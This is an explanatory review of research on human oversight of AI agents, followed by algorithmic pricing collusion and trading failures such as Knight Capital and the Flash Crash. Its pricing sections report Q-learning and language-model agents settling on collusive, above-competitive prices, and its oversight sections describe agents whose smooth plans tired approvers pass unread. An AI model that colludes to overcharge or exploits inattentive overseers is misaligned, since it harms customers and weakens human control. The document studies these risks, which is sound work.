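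A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after code that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, people will check a more reliable agent less carefully when it does fail, because they will have seen fewer visible failures. After seeing how they had done in the first round, participants fixed 51 percent of silent defects in the second, up from 28 percent. They checked about as often as before but targeted their checks better.

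In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a new display for Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web to answer questions, and tested whether it helped people check the agent's work. The original display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one added the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made, each linked to the relevant evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the other four.

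Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the old display and 37 with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that both extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers, since participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271. When they approved a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one.

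The green ticks may have contributed to that false confidence, because the display showed a tick beside a requirement even when the agent's record wrongly listed it as met. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real gain or loss in accuracy, and a different design might do better. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) offers developers a graph of the code that they can inspect and change while an agent works. This would better suit someone worried about interaction failures, because a graph shows how the parts connect.

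Developers at work have already adapted to the problem. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it ran. Many gave agents small tasks, which made watching less necessary.

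They also took shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another, however, read and approved every line of serious work and could explain each one. Interviews cannot show how many errors such shortcuts let through, but the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were designed to get past reviewers who rely on passing tests.

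### Do programmers understand code they did not write?

People find it easier to review code they wrote themselves, because they remember why they wrote it that way. Several recent experiments measure how much less people understand code when AI writes it for them.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant. On a 27-point quiz taken straight afterwards without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which matter most to someone supervising a machine. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme that included the research, describes them as mostly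 junior. The unassisted group did better on the quiz at every level of experience.

Agents that edit code directly may leave people with even less understanding than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. One group used an agent that edited their files, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so those students wrote most of the code themselves. The agent users built better games but did much worse on questions about their own code. With the agent, novices understood their code less well than experts did but produced equally accurate code, so a manager could not have told the two apart by their output. No group worked without AI, so the study compares only two ways of using it.

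*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) found that students who used ChatGPT for programming tasks understood the tasks less well than students who used only a web search, and that the gap remained two days later. Among the 55 first-year students, those with ChatGPT scored 89 percent on the tasks, and those with web search scored 69 percent. On questions about the tasks immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the web search group 53 percent. After 48 hours, the scores were 39 and 52 percent.

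Finding errors is closer to an operator's main job than remembering details. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) planted errors in code and asked 35 people to find them. On average, participants worked 20 percent faster and found 11 percent more errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with AI. This difference was modest, but participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

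Some results suggest that AI can instead help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes. Those with access to an AI assistant later did better on a test without it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their advantage when it was taken away. Shen and Tamkin found a similar difference among programmers. Those who asked for explanations averaged 65 percent or more on a quiz, while those who mainly delegated averaged below 40 percent. Participants in both trials chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious people who would have learned more anyway.

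If the way people use AI matters this much, they can in principle avoid losing understanding, but deadlines make this harder. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer as saying, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code." Teams in that study knowingly accepted working code before they could explain it, and some then had the AI repair the code when it broke. These developers understood the danger but put off dealing with it, so more time would help them much more than better displays.

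### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They agree with Bainbridge that overseers lose practice, and add that people who approve an agent's actions all day grow tired and stop reading closely. They also describe a feedback loop in training. Developers often train agents on human approval, so if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward agents for smooth plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

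Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the two papers are not fully independent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan. The second is that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools are necessary, but say that no display cures fatigue or gives overseers expertise they lack. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that an AI trained on human approval inherits the approvers' weaknesses.

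The experiments' findings on adaptation are the least secure, since they rely partly on developers' own accounts and on a small study of brain activity during essay writing. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* got better at oversight within one session once they saw their results. Most of the programming experiments also don't measure the loss of existing skills. Shen and Tamkin's participants, for example, failed to learn a library that was new to them.

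Evidence that automation erodes skill has to come from professionals. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent once its use was routine. Doctors and patients were not assigned at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced and doing real work, and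 the drop is what we would expect if relying on automation erodes skill.

Several of the remedies that Mitchell and her co-authors list are easy to try. Overseers can write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, do some of the work unaided, or swap roles. Managers can also plant known errors and count how many the overseers catch. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by adding fake images of weapons to real scans. But if one correct task is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, planted errors would have to be frequent to keep people alert, and each one takes time to deal with.

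### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard the system's output, and stop the system safely.

The experiments suggest that awareness is a weak protection. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* learned halfway through which of their solutions had failed, but were about as confident in the second half as in the first. Anomalies are also hard to notice when the system gives no sign of them, as the 43 missed defects show. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many faults an overseer must catch. A company could cite a display like the one Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built as evidence of effective oversight. That display gave clear reasons and users appreciated it,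 but they approved as many wrong answers with it as without it. A trial with planted faults would be better evidence than a description of the display.

The comparison is loose because the Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, but not most coding tools. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and few of the experiments tested such people.

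These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

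### From students to trained crews

Most of these participants worked alone for an hour or two, on a system that was new to them, with little at stake. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* reported checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. Control room crews train for years, share the work and know how serious a mistake could be. Skill also helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 percent, although these groups are very small.

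Frequent defects also make oversight easier in the laboratory. A third of the tasks in that experiment contained a silent defect, so anyone who looked hard had a good chance of finding one. An overseer whose system fails once in ten thousand runs will rarely find anything, and experiments lasting an afternoon cannot reproduce months without a failure.

In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported on licensed nuclear operators working in a full-scale plant simulator. They did not find the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues had found by pooling experiments in simpler settings. More automation did not leave these operators worse off in the way that the pooled experiments predict. This is a serious reason to doubt that laboratory results apply to power stations. It is less reassuring for a firm that has recently given its staff AI agents and has no simulator or licensed operators.

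Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to, because some faults are hard for everyone. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the billing task but only 8 percent in another. Suppose half of a system's faults are as easy as the first and half as hard as the second. One reviewer then catches about 42 percent of them. A second reviewer working independently raises the total to only about 55 percent, because both struggle with the same hard faults, which make up nearly all of what the pair misses. The total would be about 66 percent if the second reviewer had a 42 percent chance of catching each fault, whether easy or hard.

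Armed forces are buying AI agents for command and control with little evidence of how well their trained staff can supervise them. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and warned that the presence of an operator does not establish that anyone is overseeing the system. Their review did not cover experiments on people, which would be needed to assess whether operators can supervise such agents.

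## Experiments with algorithms that interact

Most of the people in those experiments supervised a single machine that made mistakes. To study failures that arise when programs interact, researchers put programs into a simulated market with no people in it and record every decision. Many of these researchers study pricing because economists can calculate beforehand what prices competition and monopoly would each produce.

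### How a program learns to set a price

The two booksellers' programs followed fixed multipliers. The programs in most of these experiments learn from experience by a method called Q-learning, which amounts to keeping a table. Each row stands for a situation and each column for a possible action. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate in its row, but sometimes picks one at random, because otherwise it would learn little about the alternatives. After each action it updates one cell:

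new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row)

α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, if the old estimate is 5.00, the program earns 0.30, and the best estimate in the next row is 5.20, then the bracketed term is 5.24 and the estimate rises to about 5.04. The program keeps a running average and contains no model of what customers want or why a price did well.

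### Two sellers that never communicate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two of these programs in a simulated market. Each chose among 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no information about demand. They chose prices at random at first, then did so less often as the session went on.

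With a production cost of 1, two competing sellers in this market should charge about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. The researchers measured the outcome by profit:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

On a scale where zero means full competition and 100 percent means monopoly, the average over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment was 85 percent. It stayed between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning settings. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

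To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95 percent of cases. Economists call the other program's response punishment, and many reserve "collusion" for high prices that punishment protects. The high prices also nearly disappeared when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not respond to a cut.

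### A threat or a habit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices again settled high, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and a forced price cut again led to a brief price war. Then they forced one program to raise its price instead. The other program cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, although a seller benefits when a rival raises its price.

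Their explanation is that the two tables together bring prices back to one resting point or cycle. In each of 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same one, so prices return after any disturbance, whether or not anyone broke an implicit agreement. In another test, each program faced a scripted rival that would charge a high price until undercut, then compete forever. In 77 percent of cases, the program undercut this rival within four rounds and permanently lost the high price.

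Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan against each program's finished table. A single price cut rarely raised profits, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best plan raised them by an average of 17.5 percent. Prices stayed high because neither program had tried the moves that would have increased its profits.

Calvano and colleagues had considered a mechanical explanation and rejected it. After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which a system simply returning to its resting state would not do. This counts against the simplest mechanical explanation. But the 17.5 percent is hard to reconcile with an effective threat, even allowing that a real rival would keep learning while being exploited. Other work also finds that threats are unnecessary. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under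 certain conditions, Q-learning sellers will keep choosing a high price without any punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which programs without enough memory to carry out a threat still reached high prices because they had explored too little.

The answer affects how we understand the role of capability in the overcharging. It would reflect a modest kind of strategic skill if the programs had learned to threaten each other, but if they had merely stopped exploring too early, better programs might have competed.

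### Traders that learn the wrong lesson

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found both mechanisms in a simulated financial market. In their main setup, two Q-learning programs receive an asset's true value in each round. They trade alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news about the asset. A market maker sets the price. When the asset is priced below its true value, a program that buys heavily pushes up the price for both. They earn more if both buy modestly, but each could then gain at the other's expense by buying heavily.

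The first route to collusion appears when there is little random trading and many investors ignore the news. The price then shows whether someone traded heavily in the last round. The programs learn to trade modestly after a moderate price movement and heavily after a large one, so heavy trading leads to a round or two of poor profits for everyone. In one such market, the programs' profits rose about 75 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, an increase of roughly 10 percent. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' tables, the extra profit disappeared. This result is better evidence of a learned response than a price war alone, though the researchers did not claim that the programs had found a perfect strategy.

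The second route appears when random trading overwhelms the price signal, or when few investors ignore the news. Dou and colleagues call it "artificial stupidity". Suppose that modest trading always earns 8, while heavy trading earns 30 or loses 10 with equal probability, for an average of 10. A program that tries heavy trading and loses 10 lowers its estimate of heavy trading and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays low. A program that gains 30 keeps trying it, and its estimate falls towards the true average. Because only overestimates get corrected, the programs come to underrate heavy trading. They all trade modestly, and together they earn more than they would under competition.

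The two routes to collusion cannot be told apart by profits alone, so the researchers forced one program to trade heavily for a round. In a market with little noise, both programs traded heavily in the next round. In a noisy market, the other program did not react, even though the forced trade had cost it money. More noise weakened the first kind of collusion and strengthened the second.

By the test in the first section, the second route is a case of too little ability, because a program that correctly estimated the value of heavy trading would have traded heavily, and the shared advantage would have disappeared. The second route still harms other investors in the simulation, because prices become less accurate and the market becomes less liquid, meaning that trades move prices more. The programs can cause this harm without a plan, a model of their rivals or an intention to deceive.

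Better programs would not necessarily solve the problem, because more ability may remove one cause of high profits and add another. Dou and colleagues found that giving the programs a longer history strengthened collusion by the first route.

A firm running one of these programs would also have trouble noticing anything wrong, because it would see steady profits and a program that follows its instructions. To diagnose the problem, the firm would have to run its program against its rivals' programs and force some unusual trades, but the rivals keep their programs secret. The firm also has little reason to close this comprehension gap, because the harm falls on other people.

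In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was no agreement or intent. Brown is right about the ordinary meaning, and the distinction could decide a court case, but it does not change the losses of the investors on the other side of the trades. Those losses are "costly" on the scale in the first section, and nothing in these experiments suggests how they could become catastrophic. Real market crashes involve faster losses and different mechanisms.

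### Language models as price setters

Q-learning programs are very simple compared with today's AI. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, set prices in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each model received plain instructions to maximise its firm's long-term profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation. It could see past prices and its own sales, but it was not given a description of demand or told that its rival was a computer. Prices still rose above the competitive level, and did so quickly because the models were already trained.

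The researchers then compared two sets of instructions that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One included a repeated reminder to focus on long-term profit, while the other included a note that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to those of a monopoly. Neither version looks improper, and a manager could easily swap one for the other without expecting customers to pay more.

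The models wrote out their reasoning, and those given the first set of instructions wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this text affected prices, the researchers reset a session to an earlier point and replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session. The model then set substantially higher prices. Reasoning about price wars was therefore part of the cause of the higher prices, although Fish and colleagues could not say what in the models' training had produced it.

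The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those available when the work began, and with two different pricing agents facing each other. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which the paper did not test. But a table of 3,375 numbers and a language model that can do advanced mathematics both ended up overcharging in similar markets, so at least in this setting, the harm does not require high capability and still occurred with a more capable model.

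### Objections, and evidence from petrol stations

The most practical objection to the Q-learning experiments is that the programs take so long to learn. With typical settings, the pricing programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is about eight years at one round every five minutes. The simulated traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but Calvano and colleagues found that the coordination was specific to each pair. When they matched trained programs with new partners, the average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but only because the programs kept learning. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off, most of the price increase disappeared permanently.

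Small changes to the market can also weaken the effect. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the programs 200 possible prices instead of 15, prices settled only 23 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They kept training fixed, so the programs had far more cells to learn about in the same time. Calvano and colleagues, who let their programs train until they settled, still found a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude at all, and notes that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

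These are good reasons not to treat the 85 percent figure as a forecast for real shops. The objection about training time doesn't apply to language models, since a firm can use one immediately, but the markets in the experiments are still small and artificial, with few sellers and customers who follow a formula.

German petrol stations provide a test outside the laboratory because they must report their price changes to a public authority. In 2024 Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu published a study of the effects of pricing software, which became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations without nearby competitors did not raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two or three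 stations competed, margins rose only once all of them had adopted it.

That pattern is what one would expect if the software reduced competition. Better demand forecasting does not easily explain it, because that should also have helped a station with no rivals. But the pattern does not show how the software would have reduced competition. Software that immediately matches a rival's price cuts removes most of the reason to make them, and it can do that without learning. The study also relies on inferences about who was using the software. It is good evidence that interacting programs can cost drivers money, but much weaker evidence that the programs learned to do so by either of the routes in the simulations.

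### When agents are supposed to cooperate

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents for tasks such as writing a program, with one agent planning, another writing and a third checking. The agents are meant to cooperate but often fail to.

Mert Cemri and colleagues examined these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Expert annotators read about 150 records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. The researchers then used an AI model to apply the same categories to more than 1,600 records from seven systems. Roughly a third of the failures arose between agents, for example when one ignored another's message or failed to ask for missing information. In one case, an agent learned that a login required a phone number as the username but did not tell the agent in charge, which kept trying the wrong one. A larger share of the failures came from how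 people had designed the team and specified its task, and the rest came from poor checking of the result.

Some of that third would not count as interaction failures in the strict sense, because an agent that ignores a clear message has a fault of its own, and a better model might not make the mistake. The study also used models that are now well out of date. Running newer models in the same teams would test the prediction, drawn earlier from Perrow and Leveson, that some failures should remain when every component improves. Cemri and colleagues instead kept the models and improved the teams' instructions and structure, which helped but left many failures.

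Failures are harder to fix when no single company controls all the agents. An insurer, for example, can redesign its own claims pipeline after a failure but can't redesign a supplier's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, divides deployments by who can make rules for the agents. In the simplest case, one organisation governs them all. In the second, several organisations put agents into a shared system under agreed rules, and in the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

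Reid and colleagues also warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". This can happen suddenly. Suppose a supervisor can properly check 60 actions an hour. The supervisor can keep up with 50 actions an hour, but at 90 the backlog grows by 30 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 240 actions are waiting, and the newest will wait four hours for a check. If the agents don't pause for approval, the supervisor is checking actions that were carried out hours earlier. If they do pause, the company loses much of the speed it was paying for, and the supervisor has a strong incentive to approve actions without reading them.

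They also worry that communication between agents may drift until people can no longer follow it. Even when every message is readable, harm can result if the agents' versions of the task gradually diverge. Suppose each handover has a 98 percent chance of preserving the meaning of the original request. After twenty handovers, the chance that the meaning has survived is about 67 percent. An agent near the end of the chain may then carry out its instructions perfectly and still do the wrong job, and a supervisor who compares its work only with those instructions will find nothing wrong.

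## Failures in algorithmic trading

Trading firms faced these problems long before companies had AI agents. They have used fast programs to trade against one another for decades, and regulators can demand their records when something goes wrong. As a result, a few trading failures are among the best-documented cases of operators losing control of automation.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

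The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old part of SMARS, called Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once the customer's whole order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete but did no harm while it was switched off.

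In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which would start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. To activate the new code, they reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Any server without the new code would therefore still run Power Peg when an order's flag was set to "yes". A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

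The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when some pre-market orders reached SMARS and an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

At 9:30 seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started sending small orders without stopping. Almost at once, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account where Knight put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and when trading was heavy it lagged and showed wrong figures.

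The engineers looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. This was sensible if the new code was to blame, but only the new code kept Power Peg from running on those servers. All seven then began running Power Peg, as the eighth already was.

Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the open. By then, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

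Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw the position at the open, and disconnecting a router need not take long, so diagnosis was the term in the timing formula that took up nearly all of the 45 minutes, as at Three Mile Island. Knight could have disconnected the router before looking for the fault, because an order router, unlike a reactor, does not overheat when it is stopped. Had it done so after five minutes, the loss at the average rate would have been about $51 million. The SEC found that the technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

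An enforced limit would have worked even better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped SMARS in under a second. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its unwanted positions. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

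Knight's case was mainly a component failure, since Power Peg was broken and one server had the wrong software. A missing connection made the failure much more expensive. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS, much as the valve's true position never reached the control room at Three Mile Island. The engineers did not understand what was happening, but Knight had also passed up earlier chances to protect itself. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could fail in a similar way. Power Peg caused the damage because it could no longer count executed shares, not because it was highly capable.

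The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a rival the next year. The harm just qualifies as serious on the scale in the first section because it nearly destroyed a firm, but it was far from catastrophic.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

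Unlike Knight's failure two years later, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 had no single faulty program or clear cause. That afternoon, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in less than five minutes and recovered most of that in the next fifteen, with no news to explain either movement.

The official report, by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), begins with the sale of E-minis, contracts traded in Chicago whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares that it owned. It used a program set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long it took.

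That afternoon, trading volume stopped being a useful guide to how much the market could absorb. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. In about 15 seconds during the worst of the crash, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to the report's figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Each resale added to the volume, which increased the amount that Waddell & Reed's program would sell next.

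*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised 2014) reports that trading volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. A program set to sell 9 percent of trading volume sells nearly eight times as fast when volume rises that much, even if no new buyers have arrived.

By 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

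The trouble had already spread to individual shares, and some kept falling. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, give the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. At one point a share in Apple sold for almost $100,000. These prices were possible because dealers had posted absurd offers they never expected anyone to accept, and for a few minutes there were no other offers to trade against. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40.

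If the official account is right, this was an interaction failure. The selling program kept selling at its 9 percent rate, the fast traders resold what they did not want to hold, and together they turned one large sale into a crash. Like the booksellers' programs, Waddell & Reed's was poorly specified, because it had no price limit. It was also not capable enough, since a slightly better program would have slowed down as the price fell. Each firm could have stopped its own program, but nobody operated the whole market.

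### Four explanations of one crash

Not everyone accepts that Waddell & Reed's sale caused the flash crash. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the order as "large but basically unremarkable", since the firm had made similar trades for decades. But the official report found that no trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a day since the start of that year. Both can be true, but then something else must have made an ordinary large order dangerous.

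The 2010 Flash Crash may have happened partly because fast traders could hold so few contracts. In a study published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade over four days. High-frequency traders and other middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while 75,000 were for sale. They could trade contracts quickly among themselves but could not absorb that many.

The fast traders' share of the blame is less clear, and the study's emphasis changed between versions. In 2014 Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could. The summary of the 2017 version reports only that the firms' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. The two findings are compatible. If the same pattern was harmless the day before the crash, testing any one of these programs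 on its own would not have revealed the danger.

Another explanation is that trading between markets broke down. SPY, a fund traded on the stock exchanges, follows the same index as the E-mini. Normally, if their prices diverge, traders buy the cheaper one and sell the other until the gap closes. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that this activity broke down, so Waddell & Reed could sell only to the buyers in Chicago. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that the E-mini became over 1 percent cheaper than SPY when the gap was at its widest. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2 to 6 percent of the order. On this account, Waddell & Reed was as much a victim of the crash as its cause. They call their evidence "suggestive", and the price gap could also have resulted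 from a crash that had already begun.

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. It alleged that his fake sell orders had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. Terrence Hendershott, an economist who gave evidence for the regulator, reached the same view in a statement that FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* quotes. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and admitted to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, according to the CFTC (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he had helped the government identify other cheats and that the judge sentenced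 him to a year of home detention.

Sarao's guilty plea does not establish that his orders caused the crash. He manipulated the same market on at least eleven other days without a crash like this one. Aldrich and colleagues also found that his orders were too far from the current price to have much effect. On a sample of days, they found little or no relationship between such distant orders and later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and they think the large sale, in an already nervous market, is enough to explain it. They concede that they cannot rule out that a program watching for distant orders reacted to his.

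The choice between these explanations matters in practice, because each points to a different remedy.

| Explanation | Who supports it | What might have prevented or limited the crash |
|---|---|---|
| A large sale by a crude program | Official report; Aldrich and colleagues | A price limit in one firm's program |
| Fast traders made the fall worse | Kirilenko and colleagues | Short pauses when sellers far outnumber buyers |
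| Trading between markets broke down | Menkveld and Yueshen | Warnings based on price gaps between exchanges |
| Fake orders misled other traders | CFTC (2016) | Catching the manipulator sooner |

Some of the disagreement is about the word "cause", since a crash can need several conditions at once, but researchers have also disagreed about facts. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that Waddell & Reed's program never placed orders for immediate sale, while Menkveld and Yueshen, who had Waddell & Reed's own records, found that half of the program's orders were for immediate sale. Nobody outside the trading firms has seen the code of the other programs that were running. Kirilenko and colleagues say that the CFTC closed off academic access to its data after their first results came out.

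Yueshen writes that "we still don't understand the true cause". If specialists with years to work and records accurate to the millisecond cannot agree on the cause, the people on duty had no chance of diagnosing it in thirteen minutes. Yet the market recovered within the hour, so even a near-total lack of understanding does not by itself lead to lasting harm.

### Treasury bonds and very short spikes

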